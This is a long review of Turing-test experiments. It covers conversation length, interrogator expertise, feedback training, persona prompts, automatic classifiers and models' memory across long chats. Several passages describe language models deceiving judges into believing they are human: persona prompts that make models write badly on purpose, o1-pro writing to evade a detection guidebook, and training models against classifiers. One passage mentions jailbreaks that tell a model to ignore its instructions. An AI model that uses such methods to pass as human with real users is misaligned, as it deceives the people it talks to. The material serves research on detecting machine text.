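A bad blunder can reveal a machine at once, but most clues are weak. An odd phrase, for example, makes it only slightly more likely that the writer is a machine. A judge who faces one human and one machine, and knows nothing else about them, starts at odds of 1 to 1, and each clue multiplies those odds by some number. Statisticians often measure a clue by how much it adds to the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, because multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms.

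Suppose each message adds an average of 0.02 to the log-odds in favour of the right answer, which multiplies the odds by about 1.02. After 22 messages the total is 0.44, and the odds are e^0.44, or about 1.6 to 1. A two-hour test with one question and one reply a minute has 240 messages, which bring the total to 4.8 and the odds to about 120 to 1.

These odds are for an average conversation, but some conversations contain more clues than others. If the total evidence follows a bell curve, an ideal judge would be right in 68% of conversations with 22 messages and in 94% of those with 240. The machine would still fool the judge in about one in sixteen two-hour interviews.

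The figure of 0.02 is only an illustration, and the calculation also assumes that the clues are independent, that they never run out, and that the judge reads them correctly. Real clues repeat. If a machine is always too polite, the judge learns something from the first few polite replies but very little from the fiftieth. If each message provides 1% less evidence than the one before, the odds after 22 messages are about 1.5 to 1, almost the same as they would be without the decline. After 240 messages they are only about 6 to 1, and they never pass 7.4 to 1. An experiment that stops at 22 messages could not distinguish declining evidence from constant evidence.

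Judges can also misread clues. If they take slang as a sign of a human, and the machine uses more slang than the human foil, a longer test would make their verdicts less accurate, because each message pushes them towards the wrong answer.

### Five minutes and fifteen minutes

The fullest evidence on conversation length comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May. It covers the five-minute games that GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time and adds an experiment with fifteen-minute games.

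For the five-minute games, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human foil. Interrogators could send up to 300 characters at a time and could stop early. In the 1,023 games that Jones and Bergen analysed, the median length was 8 messages and 4.2 minutes.

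In the longer test, 205 people recruited through Prolific played 396 games. Nobody could stop early, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Meta's Llama 3.1 won 56%. ELIZA won only 17%, so the interrogators were paying enough attention to catch a weak machine. Even with nearly three times as many messages as before, interrogators did no better than guessing against either language model.

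Only Prolific participants played the fifteen-minute games. Against them, Llama's win rate fell from 65% in five-minute games to 56% in fifteen-minute games, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Llama's overall win rate was 56% at both lengths because the five-minute figure also includes games against students, of which Llama won 45%. Either fall among Prolific participants could be due to chance. Both together would arise by chance about 3% of the time if all the games were independent, but they were not, because each interrogator played several. The results hint that longer conversations help interrogators, but they are not enough to show that interrogators can identify the machine in fifteen minutes.

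Llama's results also give a rough estimate of how much evidence each message adds. The log-odds of a correct verdict rose by 0.38 over 14 extra messages, or about 0.027 per message. The margin of error runs from slightly below zero to about 0.06, so the true value could be zero or three times the 0.02 in the example.

Within the five-minute games, Jones and Bergen found no clear overall link between conversation length and accuracy. Interrogators did better in longer games against Llama but worse in longer games against ELIZA. The ELIZA result probably arose because interrogators could stop early. Those who quickly recognized the program could end the game, so the longer games were mostly played by people who were still unsure. Within the fifteen-minute games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

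### What the interrogators did with their time

In the five-minute experiments, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the other party's day or job. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games, and asked whether the other party was human in 19%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

The most accurate interrogators typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions, often by telling it to ignore everything it had been told before. Few people did either. Weintraub had already recommended gibberish against his own program after the first Loebner contest. Jones and Bergen note, however, that the tactics may not explain the accuracy, since people who think of them may be better interrogators anyway.

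When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style (27%) and how the conversation flowed (23%). They were most accurate when they judged by how a party handled questions, such as always asking one back, or by what it didn't know. A party that didn't know something was more likely to be the human.

Interrogators' accuracy was not consistently related to how much they said they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots. The interrogators were ordinary participants rating their own knowledge, so the result does not show how AI researchers would do. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts and rewarding correct verdicts. They also suggest tests lasting one or several hours, which they think might be more demanding.

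More time may not help an interrogator much if they spend it on small talk. A model can talk about its weekend for a long time without making a mistake, and its tenth answer about hobbies probably reveals little that the first nine did not. An interrogator with a plan could use two hours very differently, but no one in these games had time to carry one out.

### How much the persona prompt matters

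Without a persona, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its five-minute games and Llama 38%. Even in these games, Jones and Bergen helped the models by telling them in the prompt that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator they were human. The prompt also included the human players' instructions, a description of the interface and recent news. Jones and Bergen chose the longer prompt, which added a character to play, after trying five prompts on seven models.

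In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can seem human but may be less able to work out what that takes. A more recent model, ChatGPT 5.2, apparently could. *Cultural Competence in Context* describes a Finnish test in which researchers told the model about the experiment and asked it to write the persona prompt itself. The prompt describes a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who types quickly, avoids lists, doesn't constantly agree with people, and sometimes forgets details or dodges a question. The model passed with this prompt, but it had one advantage, since the researchers told it how long the human's answer was so that it could match the length.

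Jones and Bergen remark that their human participants might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. The participants had instructions to seem human but no guidance on how interrogators expect a human to sound. Better preparation may therefore explain some of the machine's lead in the short games.

A persona may be less useful in a two-hour test than in a five-minute one, which leaves the interrogator little time to pursue a vague answer about a hometown. In the longer test, the interrogator can return to the hometown an hour later, and the machine has to remember what it said.

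### Games without a time limit

Temtsin and colleagues attribute the recent passes to time limits. They argue that time pressure makes people choose simpler strategies, and that a machine can use up the time by writing long replies. In a three-party game, the interrogator also has to divide five minutes between two conversations. Their own experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, reported in a revised paper in August 2026, had no time limit.

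The study included 37 games in which GPT-4-Turbo played against a human, and 37 in which a man pretended to be a woman, as in Turing's original game. Each participant played only once, after practising with the chat software. Each interrogator sat alone in a room with two laptops, one for each hidden party, and gave a verdict by sticking a note marked "COMPUTER" on one laptop and a note marked "HUMAN" on the other.

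Of the 37 interrogators who questioned GPT-4-Turbo, 36 identified it. In the game between a man and a woman, only 16 of 37 correctly told them apart. To pass under Turing's scoring rule, the machine had to fool interrogators about as often as the men did, but it fooled them far less often. One paragraph in the results swaps the two games' figures, but the abstract and the statistical tables show which figures belong to which game.

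The games with the machine lasted about 14 minutes on average, and the man-and-woman games about 24. Temtsin and colleagues found that duration had no significant effect on accuracy, but their estimate, which covers both kinds of game, is compatible with either no effect or a large one. Only one interrogator got the answer wrong in the games with the machine, so the experiment could hardly have detected an effect there. The interrogators also decided when to stop, as in the five-minute games in San Diego, so a long game may only mean that the interrogator found the choice difficult.

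Temtsin and colleagues suggest that machines may have passed earlier tests because the time limits were shorter, since most of their own interrogators took more than five minutes. The fifteen-minute games count against this explanation, because interrogators still could not pick out GPT-5 or Llama in games slightly longer than the average Canterbury game with the machine.

Removing the time limit does not guarantee a long test, because people stop when they feel sure. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which interrogators must tell someone they know from an impersonator. In a pilot study, interrogators were allowed twenty minutes but consistently decided within ten. The Kapor–Kurzweil bet avoids this by setting two hours for each interview.

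The Finnish games lasted longer, from 30 to 100 minutes, but the judges asked a median of only five questions. Each judge was also answering another judge's questions on the same screen, and had to give a verdict and a reason after every answer. A game could therefore last an hour but contain less conversation than fifteen minutes in the San Diego experiment.

After individual questions, the Finnish judges were right 66 times, wrong 70 times and undecided 42 times. In their final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Considering the whole conversation made them more willing to choose, but their choices were still right only about half the time. Their reliance on colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human helps to explain this. Judges cited it in 23 cases and were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. More questions would not have helped a judge who kept relying on that clue.

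### Ten short games and a reading test

Restrepo Echavarría ran ten seven-minute games with ChatGPT-4, and interrogators identified it in nine. If they had only been guessing, the probability of their being right in exactly nine games would have been 0.98%, so they probably weren't guessing. According to Temtsin and colleagues, Restrepo Echavarría mistakenly gave this figure as the probability of ChatGPT-4 passing. With ten games, the true rate of correct verdicts could be anything from about 55% to nearly 100%. Temtsin and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the interrogators held the two conversations at the same time or one after the other. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, also disputes the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails.

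*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) studied length more systematically, but its participants only read conversations. Each saw a real Reddit discussion beside one that a language model had written on the same topic, and had to say which was real. The discussions contained 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 comments. The 203 participants made 1,205 judgments, of which 61% were correct.

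The researchers had expected longer discussions to be easier, but found no significant effect of length. They estimated an effect of 0.012 units of log-odds per comment, with a margin of error from about −0.013 to 0.037, so both zero and 0.02 remain plausible. Accuracy was highest at eight comments. By their figures, a typical reader had a 49% chance of being right about a single comment by Llama 3, 66% with eight comments and 55% with sixteen. They suggest that readers of the longest discussions may have become tired, or that longer discussions contain enough natural variety to hide the machine. If tiredness was the reason, it could matter even more in a two-hour test. But an interrogator, unlike these readers, can ask questions and change the subject when a line of questioning isn't working.

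### Why the results differ

The table compares the results of these three-party Turing tests. It leaves out ELIZA and the five-minute games in which the models had no persona.

| Machine | Length | Interrogators | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | up to 5 minutes | San Diego students and Prolific participants | 69 of 254 (27%) |
| Llama 3.1 | up to 5 minutes | San Diego students and Prolific participants | 108 of 247 (44%) |
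| Llama 3.1 | 15 minutes | Prolific participants | 67 of 151 (44%) |
| GPT-5 | 15 minutes | Prolific participants | 61 of 150 (41%) |
| ChatGPT-4 | 7 minutes | Restrepo Echavarría's volunteers | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | no limit, about 14 minutes on average | University of Canterbury participants | 36 of 37 (97%) |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | no limit, 30 to 100 minutes | Finnish volunteers | 17 of 36 (47%) |

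Interrogators did very well in seven-minute games against ChatGPT-4 but no better than chance in much longer games against ChatGPT 5.2, so length doesn't explain the pattern.

The age of the machines explains more, but it seems to be only part of the reason. OpenAI released GPT-4-Turbo in November 2023, nearly three years before the revised Canterbury paper appeared, and the two machines that interrogators caught most often are the two oldest. But Llama 3.1 is only eight months younger than GPT-4-Turbo and did far better. Jones and Bergen also cite an earlier two-party experiment in which GPT-4 with a persona passed as human 54% of the time, although a two-party test is probably easier for the machine.

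The prompts differed too. The Canterbury prompt told GPT-4-Turbo to play a student at the university, write in "formal language", keep to two sentences and make frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd combination for a student in a chat. The San Diego persona used slang. In the Reddit experiment, 82.5% of the comments from the most successful readers mentioned style, often that the machine's writing was too formal or polished. The Canterbury prompt also asked the model to wait before answering, which a model cannot do unless the surrounding software holds back the reply. Jones and Bergen's software did this, with a longer delay for longer messages.

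The setting may also have helped the Canterbury interrogators. They played a single game in a quiet room after practising, while Prolific participants played several games in a row, wherever they were. The San Diego students were more accurate than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask about their campus. The Canterbury interrogators could do the same, because the machine claimed to be a student at their university. GPT-4.5 still won 69% of its games against the San Diego students.

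These differences occur together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Running GPT-4-Turbo at Canterbury with the San Diego persona would show the effect of the prompt, and running GPT-5 there with the original prompt would show how much the model matters.

### From fifteen minutes to two hours

The available figures are far too imprecise to extrapolate to a long test. At the pace of the fifteen-minute games, two hours would produce about 176 messages in each conversation. If the hint of improvement against Llama is real and continues at the same rate, interrogators would be right about 98% of the time. At the lower end of the margin of error, they would be right only 23% of the time, and at the upper end almost always. All of these estimates depend on the 176th message helping interrogators as much as the tenth.

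In two hours, interrogators can also try things that no one could try in these games. They can teach the other party a new game and then play it, or ask for a story and question its details an hour later. Without the 300-character limit, they can paste in several pages and ask what is wrong with the text. But interrogators get tired, and so do the foils, whose answers may become short and careless while the machine's stay the same.

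An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning interrogators to fifteen minutes or two hours with the same machine, the same prompt and the same kind of foil. Every game should run its full length, because if interrogators could stop early, the difficult games would again last longest. If two hours raised accuracy to 75%, about 30 two-hour games would usually be enough to distinguish that accuracy from guessing. In a three-party test, this would take 60 hours of the interrogators' time and 60 of the foils'. Distinguishing 60% accuracy from guessing would take about 200 games.

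## Do expert and motivated interrogators do better?

Most of the interrogators in these experiments were students or online workers, and few had any special skill at the task. At least three kinds of expertise matter here, and a person can have one without the others. An AI researcher knows how language models go wrong. An astrophysicist can tell a sound explanation of a supernova from a glib one. A copy editor who corrects ChatGPT's drafts all day may recognise its prose within a paragraph. Barnett's rules call for people like the AI researcher, but the best results so far come from people like the copy editor.

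### A specialist questions a specialist

Edward Feigenbaum pioneered expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's reasoning in a narrow field. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), he argued that Turing's test mainly measures breadth, and proposed another test to measure the quality of reasoning. The organisers choose three fields, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each, a member of the US National Academies plays against the machine, and another member from the same field judges. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague. The players may use the field's jargon, so that poor everyday English does not give the machine away. The machine passes if at least one of the three judges cannot reliably identify it.

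If a machine is compared with a leading topologist, it could not get away with saying that it knows no topology. An expert judge can also tell whether an answer is right, not just whether it sounds right. But expertise in one field is enough to pass, so a machine could succeed with superb astrophysics and little else.

Much also depends on what "reliably" means. Suppose the judges in all three fields pick out the machine three times in four. After five games, a judge would need a perfect score to show, by the usual 5% standard, that they were not guessing, and each judge has only a 24% chance of getting one. The machine would almost certainly escape reliable detection in at least one field. Even with 30 games per field, the chance of that would be about 28%.

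Feigenbaum noticed the paradox that an "ultraintelligent" computer would be easy to tell from the elite scientist because it would offer correct or interesting theories that no human had reached. A machine that solved the invariant subspace problem during an interview, for example, would fail the test. Specialists are most likely to recognise such work, so they may expose a machine for being too good when a lay judge could not.

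Feigenbaum did not run his test. Weaker evidence comes from teachers, who are specialists in student essays. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which experienced teachers were slightly better than novices at recognising high-quality machine-written essays, but could not tell which weak essays were machine-written. They apparently did not expect a machine to write badly on purpose, though models given a persona are often prompted to do so.

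### Practice at spotting machine text

The most impressive human detectors so far were freelancers who often wrote or edited with language models. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine people to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words and say whether a person or a language model had written each one. GPT-4o wrote half of the first batch of 60 articles. Four of the readers never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. They labelled 57% of the GPT-4o articles as machine-written, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. The other five, who were the frequent users, correctly labelled 93% of the GPT-4o articles and mislabelled about 3% of the human ones. Across five batches totalling 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once.

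Russell and colleagues found one almost perfect reader among their first five, noticed that this person edited machine text every day, and recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. All four did well. The resulting group of five is small, but its members were not simply the top scorers from a large pool.

The practised readers knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed when every quoted expert spoke the same way. One reader spotted the recurring names Emily and Sarah, at least one of which appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The other readers tended to treat any fancy word as a sign of a machine. They also thought machines made more grammatical mistakes than people, when in fact they made fewer.

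Other studies find no benefit from exposure to AI alone. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) cites work by Chein and colleagues in which seeing more mixed human and AI content online did not improve detection. Milička and colleagues also found no significant difference based on how often people used AI. These results may be compatible with the freelancers' success, because an editor has to study each sentence to decide what to change, while someone who asks a chatbot for recipes has no reason to.

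Professional knowledge of AI seems to help less. Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for interrogators who said they knew more about language models. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts to judge captions, word associations and conversations (*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, the 2025 preprint of their *Nature Human Behaviour* study). The experts recognised machine answers more often than other people did, but were no better at recognising human ones.

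Neither the freelancers nor these 33 experts could ask follow-up questions, as an interrogator can. The freelancers also read polished articles, which are long enough for a model's favourite phrases to recur. Chat messages are short and casual, though 120 replies of 30 words each would still give a judge 3,600 words to study. It is unclear whether the freelancers' skill would carry over to detecting a machine that imitates a slangy teenager.

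### Training judges with feedback

If practice helps, organisers might be able to train good judges instead of looking for them. Milička and colleagues showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was human. Half the participants learned after each pair whether they had been right. This group averaged 65% correct, and the other group averaged 55%. Each further pair raised the odds of a correct answer by about 5% for participants who got feedback, while the others did not improve.

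Feedback seems to have worked largely by correcting false beliefs. People tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one, and this tendency was much stronger in the group without feedback. Members of that group did worse than chance when they were most confident. A few people were repeatedly wrong, presumably because they kept applying the same bad rule. Even distinguished judges are at serious risk of this if their guesses have never been checked.

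Zhang and colleagues also gave their judges feedback, and found only a slight improvement that could have been due to chance. Their judges had few practice trials, as did those in the Czech experiment, who saw 17 pairs, so neither study shows what a month of training would do. A serious panel could spend weeks questioning current models and human volunteers, learning immediately after each judgement whether it was right.

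### Judges with something to gain

Rahimov and colleagues tested whether better conditions help ordinary judges. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and ran two versions of the test with the same language model. In the simple version, a judge chatted with one hidden party for two minutes and received 50 cents whatever the verdict. In the stricter version, the judge questioned a person and the machine side by side for five minutes, and the judge and that person each earned another 50 cents if the judge was right. The stricter version also used a short quiz to screen out people who had not read the instructions.

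| | Simple test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a persona prompt | 28 of 41 correct (68%) | 27 of 29 correct (93%) |
| Model with a persona prompt | 18 of 41 correct (44%) | 22 of 31 correct (71%) |

Judges did much better in the stricter test, and chance alone would rarely produce differences this large. But Rahimov and colleagues changed the length, the number of parties, the screening and the pay all at once, so it is impossible to tell which of these helped. The percentages are also not fully comparable, because the hidden party in the simple test was always a machine. A judge who distrusted everybody would have scored 100% in that test, but would still have had to choose between two parties in the stricter one.

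The fifty-cent bonus may have made the judges more attentive, but it does not seem to have made their questioning more inventive or better planned. Rahimov and colleagues sorted the 31 conversations from the stricter test with the persona by topic, and the most common topic was the weather, which came up in 11. Judges who turned to humour, logic or human experience were right more often, but only six conversations went beyond the three most common topics.

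The result also provides little evidence about how a strong machine would do, because the model, Llama 3.2 1B, was very small. With 31 games, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 84%. Five minutes is also far short of a long test. To isolate the effect of motivation, researchers would have to vary only the reward, preferably with sums large enough to matter to an expert.

### What a simple program can detect

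A machine may leave traces that a human judge misses. In an October 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, which includes 72,191 tests, human judges usually read a single answer or a finished conversation and said whether it came from a person or a machine. In conversations, they recognised people 66% of the time and machines only 47%.

Most of the AI judges were much simpler than the language models they judged. They were classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones. A language model first turned each text into a list of numbers, and the classifier was trained to separate the human lists from the machine ones. For image captions, the classifier recognised 72% of the human ones and 83% of the machine ones without access to the pictures, compared with 67% and 46% for human judges. In conversations, it received only one sentence at a time but still recognised people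 65% of the time and machines 67%.

So the text contained evidence that most human judges missed. If a judge could extract as much from each sentence as the classifier did, and the sentences gave independent evidence, a majority vote over 25 sentences would be right about 95% of the time. The real figure would be lower because a model's sentences share patterns, but a two-hour test would produce many more than 25 sentences.

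A human expert may not be able to learn to spot the patterns the classifier used. Zhang and colleagues compared word lengths, punctuation, parts of speech and other simple features, and none reliably separated people from machines. Those patterns may be spread over hundreds of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. A judge also could not run such a program during the test under the bet's rules.

The classifier also had an advantage that no judge will have in a real test, since it had trained on labelled answers from the same machines. When Zhang and colleagues gave it only as many examples as people had seen in the feedback trials, people beat it on captions, it stayed ahead on word associations, and the two did about equally well on conversations. When it had to judge conversations by a model it had never seen, as a human expert testing a secret new model would, it did slightly worse than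 people.

Being able to ask questions may matter more than being skilled at spotting a machine. Zhang and colleagues also ran live tests in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo side by side for up to 20 exchanges. The judges identified the machine every time, even though people who only read conversations had found such models hard to spot. This was partly because the model said it was an AI when asked something unsafe, and because it could handle chemistry and physics jargon that stumped the people being questioned. Against Llama 3 70B with its safeguards turned off, 28 judges made some mistakes over 188 games, though they did better as the number of exchanges grew.

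### Clues go out of date

A judge's knowledge of machines comes from those the judge has already met. Russell and colleagues tested what happens when a machine is given that knowledge. They paid their five practised readers $45 each to list the clues they used, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told OpenAI's o1-pro to write articles that would fool anyone using the guidebook.

By majority vote, the readers still caught all 30 of these articles. Their average individual detection rate fell from 93% in the first batch to 74%. Nearly all of the fall came from one reader, who had caught 93% of GPT-4o's paraphrased articles, then 17% of o1-pro's ordinary ones and none of those written with the guidebook. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used plenty of both. The other readers relied on different clues, such as the quotations or the flow of the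 argument, and outvoted this one.

This is a good reason to use several judges with different habits. The bet uses three, and the machine has to persuade two of them. If three of these five readers had been picked at random to judge each guidebook article, and their mistakes had been independent, the machine would have won the vote about 9% of the time, although it never won against all five.

The readers evidently knew more than they had put in the guidebook. Russell and colleagues also gave the guidebook to GPT-4o and used it as a detector. It caught all of the ordinary GPT-4o articles, but only 3% of those that o1-pro had written to evade the guidebook. Kapor expected tacit knowledge to defeat the machine because people cannot write down what it is like to have a body. The tacit knowledge that helped the judges in this study was their sense of what makes a text look wrong, which they could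 not fully write down.

Besides writing a better prompt, developers can train a model on chats by real people, or reward it whenever a classifier like Zhang and colleagues' labels its replies as human. They can use any automatic detector this way. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* also cites work by Pedrotti and colleagues in which rewriting machine text in a more human style greatly reduced the accuracy of automatic detectors. Human experts are slower and more expensive to train against, but once they publish a clue, developers can teach a model to avoid it.

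Judges can learn too, but they usually have to wait until a model is available, while its developers can practise against every published clue before the test. Judges who trained on GPT-4o might look for the names Emily and Sarah in a model that stopped using them long ago. If that model passed, the result would partly reflect the judges' outdated knowledge.

Organisers could test the judges beforehand by asking them to tell several known models, including the newest available, from human participants. If the panel could not identify a model that other experts identified easily, its failure to identify the new machine would be weak evidence of that machine's capability. The published result should name the machine tested, the models the judges practised on, and when they practised.

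## Memory, consistency and learning during hours of questioning

Some questions are useful only after a long wait, and a five-minute test ends while everything the candidate has said is still fresh. In two hours, the judge can return to a remark from the first ten minutes, check whether several stories about the same childhood fit together, or argue with an opinion and see whether the candidate changes it for a good reason. She can also teach the candidate something and test it on the material an hour later.

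### How a language model keeps track of a conversation

A language model keeps no memory of its own between messages, so in the second hour it can use the judge's first remark only if that remark is still in its context window.

A two-hour chat fits easily in the context window of some language models. Suppose the judge asks one question a minute, the questions average 15 words and the replies 30. The conversation would then be 5,400 words, or roughly 7,200 tokens. Even if both parties typed 60 words a minute without stopping, they would produce only 14,400 words, or about 19,000 tokens. Several of the models that *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested on text games can take in about a million tokens. Even the longer chat would fill less than 2% of that window, and most of it would still be empty if the judge pasted in a whole novel.

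The model's hidden reasoning takes up more of the context window than the chat does. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each of 120 replies and the software keeps all of it, the reasoning adds 120,000 tokens. That still fits, but at this rate the window would be full after about 16 hours.

When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software has to leave something out. It can drop the oldest messages or have the model replace them with a summary, which developers call compaction. It can also save facts in searchable notes outside the model and copy the relevant ones back when they seem to be needed. Each method can lose information. A summary may keep the judge's question but omit the joke she made about it, and a search may miss the relevant note.

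A model can also learn a new game from the conversation. This in-context learning leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so what it learned is lost in a new conversation that doesn't include the old text or any notes. To change the model permanently, its developers would have to train it further. A person who learns a game over lunch usually remembers some of it the next day.

### Finding an early remark

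Researchers test long-term memory with LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about earlier conversations between a user and an assistant. According to *RecMem* (2026), each question in the standard version comes with about 115,000 tokens of conversation, equivalent to 16 two-hour chats at the pace above. Some questions are about what the assistant itself said. A machine needs this kind of memory to keep an invented life story consistent. Other questions, according to *DeferMem* (2026), test whether the system declines to answer when it lacks the information.

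*MemStrata* (2026) reports 95% accuracy on LongMemEval for a memory system that uses a small, locally run model, but results vary a lot with the set-up. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), a DeepSeek model with the full history in its context and its reasoning turned off scored about 67%, and the best memory system tested with the same model did about as well. Still, a leading model will probably answer correctly if a judge only asks it to repeat something from the first ten minutes.

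Such questions test only part of what people mean by remembering. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) points out that most of these benchmarks ask about explicitly stated facts, in questions that usually resemble the original statements. In conversation, people also have to notice when an old remark is relevant without being reminded of it.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 209 tasks in Chinese, each lasting 12 to 76 turns. In one, the user casually complains about cat hair on the couch. More than 40 turns later, after talk of skincare, television and yoga, the user asks for ten easy flowers for the home. Lilies are poisonous to cats, so an answer that includes them fails. Other tasks test whether a model uses the latest version of a price, or works out that "it" refers to something from 20 turns earlier.

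GPT-5.5 did best of the 22 configurations Ye and colleagues tested, but only 41.1% of its responses met every requirement. It would do better in an ordinary chat, because the tasks were picked from a larger pool partly for their difficulty. Some have more than a hundred separate requirements, and most people would presumably fail those too. The cat question is much more useful to a judge than these tasks, because a person who likes cats might well remember the couch.

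### When a task arrives in pieces

Models also do worse when they receive a problem bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 tasks that models could mostly do and split each into several messages. In one task, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, or 8 an hour. He therefore gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

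In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long Jay will need, then gives the facts one at a time. If the fact about melting comes last, a model may already have divided 60 by 20 and answered three hours, and it then has to abandon that answer. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer too early, guess at what they haven't been told, and then rely on their own guesses. They also give too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in the middle.

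Laban and colleagues tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations and found that performance fell by an average of 39% when tasks were split across several messages instead of given in one. Splitting the text lost little information, because models given all the pieces at once kept 95% of their performance. The models also kept most of their ability. Over ten runs of each task, the score near the top of the range fell by only 16%, but the gap between a model's good and bad runs more than doubled.

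Later models still have the problem, though its size depends on the task:

- The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team tested newer models, the average loss was 33%, and some lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.
- Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, had the simulated user add details, change them and switch tasks. After six such changes, GPT-5.5's accuracy on school-level maths fell from 99% to 80.5%. On a set of real software problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86% to 84%.
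- Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, let ten models look up documents to answer questions. Spreading a question over several turns reduced the quality of the answers by 11.7% on average.
- In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, because the AI judge did not see the evidence from earlier steps.

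*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains the most useful result for an interrogator. In some of its conversations, the simulated user suggests a change and then rejects it. For example, the user wants to buy four bags, considers buying two, and decides to stay with four. The total should stay at $300, but a model that uses the suggestion but not the rejection will answer $150.

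Chen and colleagues gave 414 tasks to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The models got 91.7% right when each task came in one message, 55.4% when it came in pieces over several messages, and 47.4% when the user also made a suggestion and then rejected it. Four of the models scored about 21 percentage points lower with four rejected suggestions than with none. When a rejected suggestion led to a new mistake, the answer contained the rejected idea about 60% of the time.

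Better storage doesn't seem to solve the problems models have with tasks split across several messages. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini got 53.6% of these tasks right, 54.7% with a summary of the conversation, and 56.5% with an external memory store. It got 73.9% when a second model rewrote the messages as one clear request. The information was already in the context, but the model had trouble working out what the user now wanted.

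Developers can train much of the weakness away. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models learned from their own better performance on undivided tasks and recovered 75% to 100% of the loss. A developer could also put a rewriting step like Liu and colleagues' between the judge and the machine. A judge who relies on this weakness should check that current models still have it. The figures also compare models only with themselves, and people lose track of changing instructions too, so the judge should set the foils the same problems.

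### Staying in character

A machine in a Turing test has to play the same person for two hours. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could keep up a role for more than 100 rounds. It used eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. In half of the conversations, the user asked the character about itself, for example what its favourite book was, and in the rest the user wanted ordinary help, such as a four-day plan for Lyon or a shortbread recipe.

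The models became less convincing in both kinds of conversation, especially when helping with ordinary tasks. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's and towards those the same model gave without a persona. The longest conversations were between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, which fitted within every model's context window.

This suggests that judges should give the machine routine tasks. A question about its childhood prompts the model to answer in its human persona, whereas a request for a packing list encourages a return to the style of a helpful assistant, with headings and cheerful tips. A human foil would more likely write "passport, pants, charger" and ask why the judge wants a list.

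One proposed explanation is that the model loses track of the persona prompt as more text follows it. A 500-word prompt makes up half of the text after the first 500 words of chat, but less than a tenth after 5,400. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. The experiment suggested that attention to the prompt fades as the conversation grows. If so, the software can easily counter the drift by inserting the prompt again before every reply, where the judge won't see it.

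Models can also drift away from their usual assistant manner. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), three open models drifted most in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in long programming sessions across models from 10 organisations, although the amount varied widely and one model hardly changed. Such drift might help a machine that is trying not to sound like an assistant, so an interrogator who spends an hour on grief and consciousness may be choosing the subjects on which it sounds most human.

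### Learning a game with unknown rules

An invented game is a good test of learning because nobody can have read about it, but it matters a lot whether the judge explains the rules. Battleday and colleagues wrote 70 small text games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, knaves start telling the truth when knights outnumber them.

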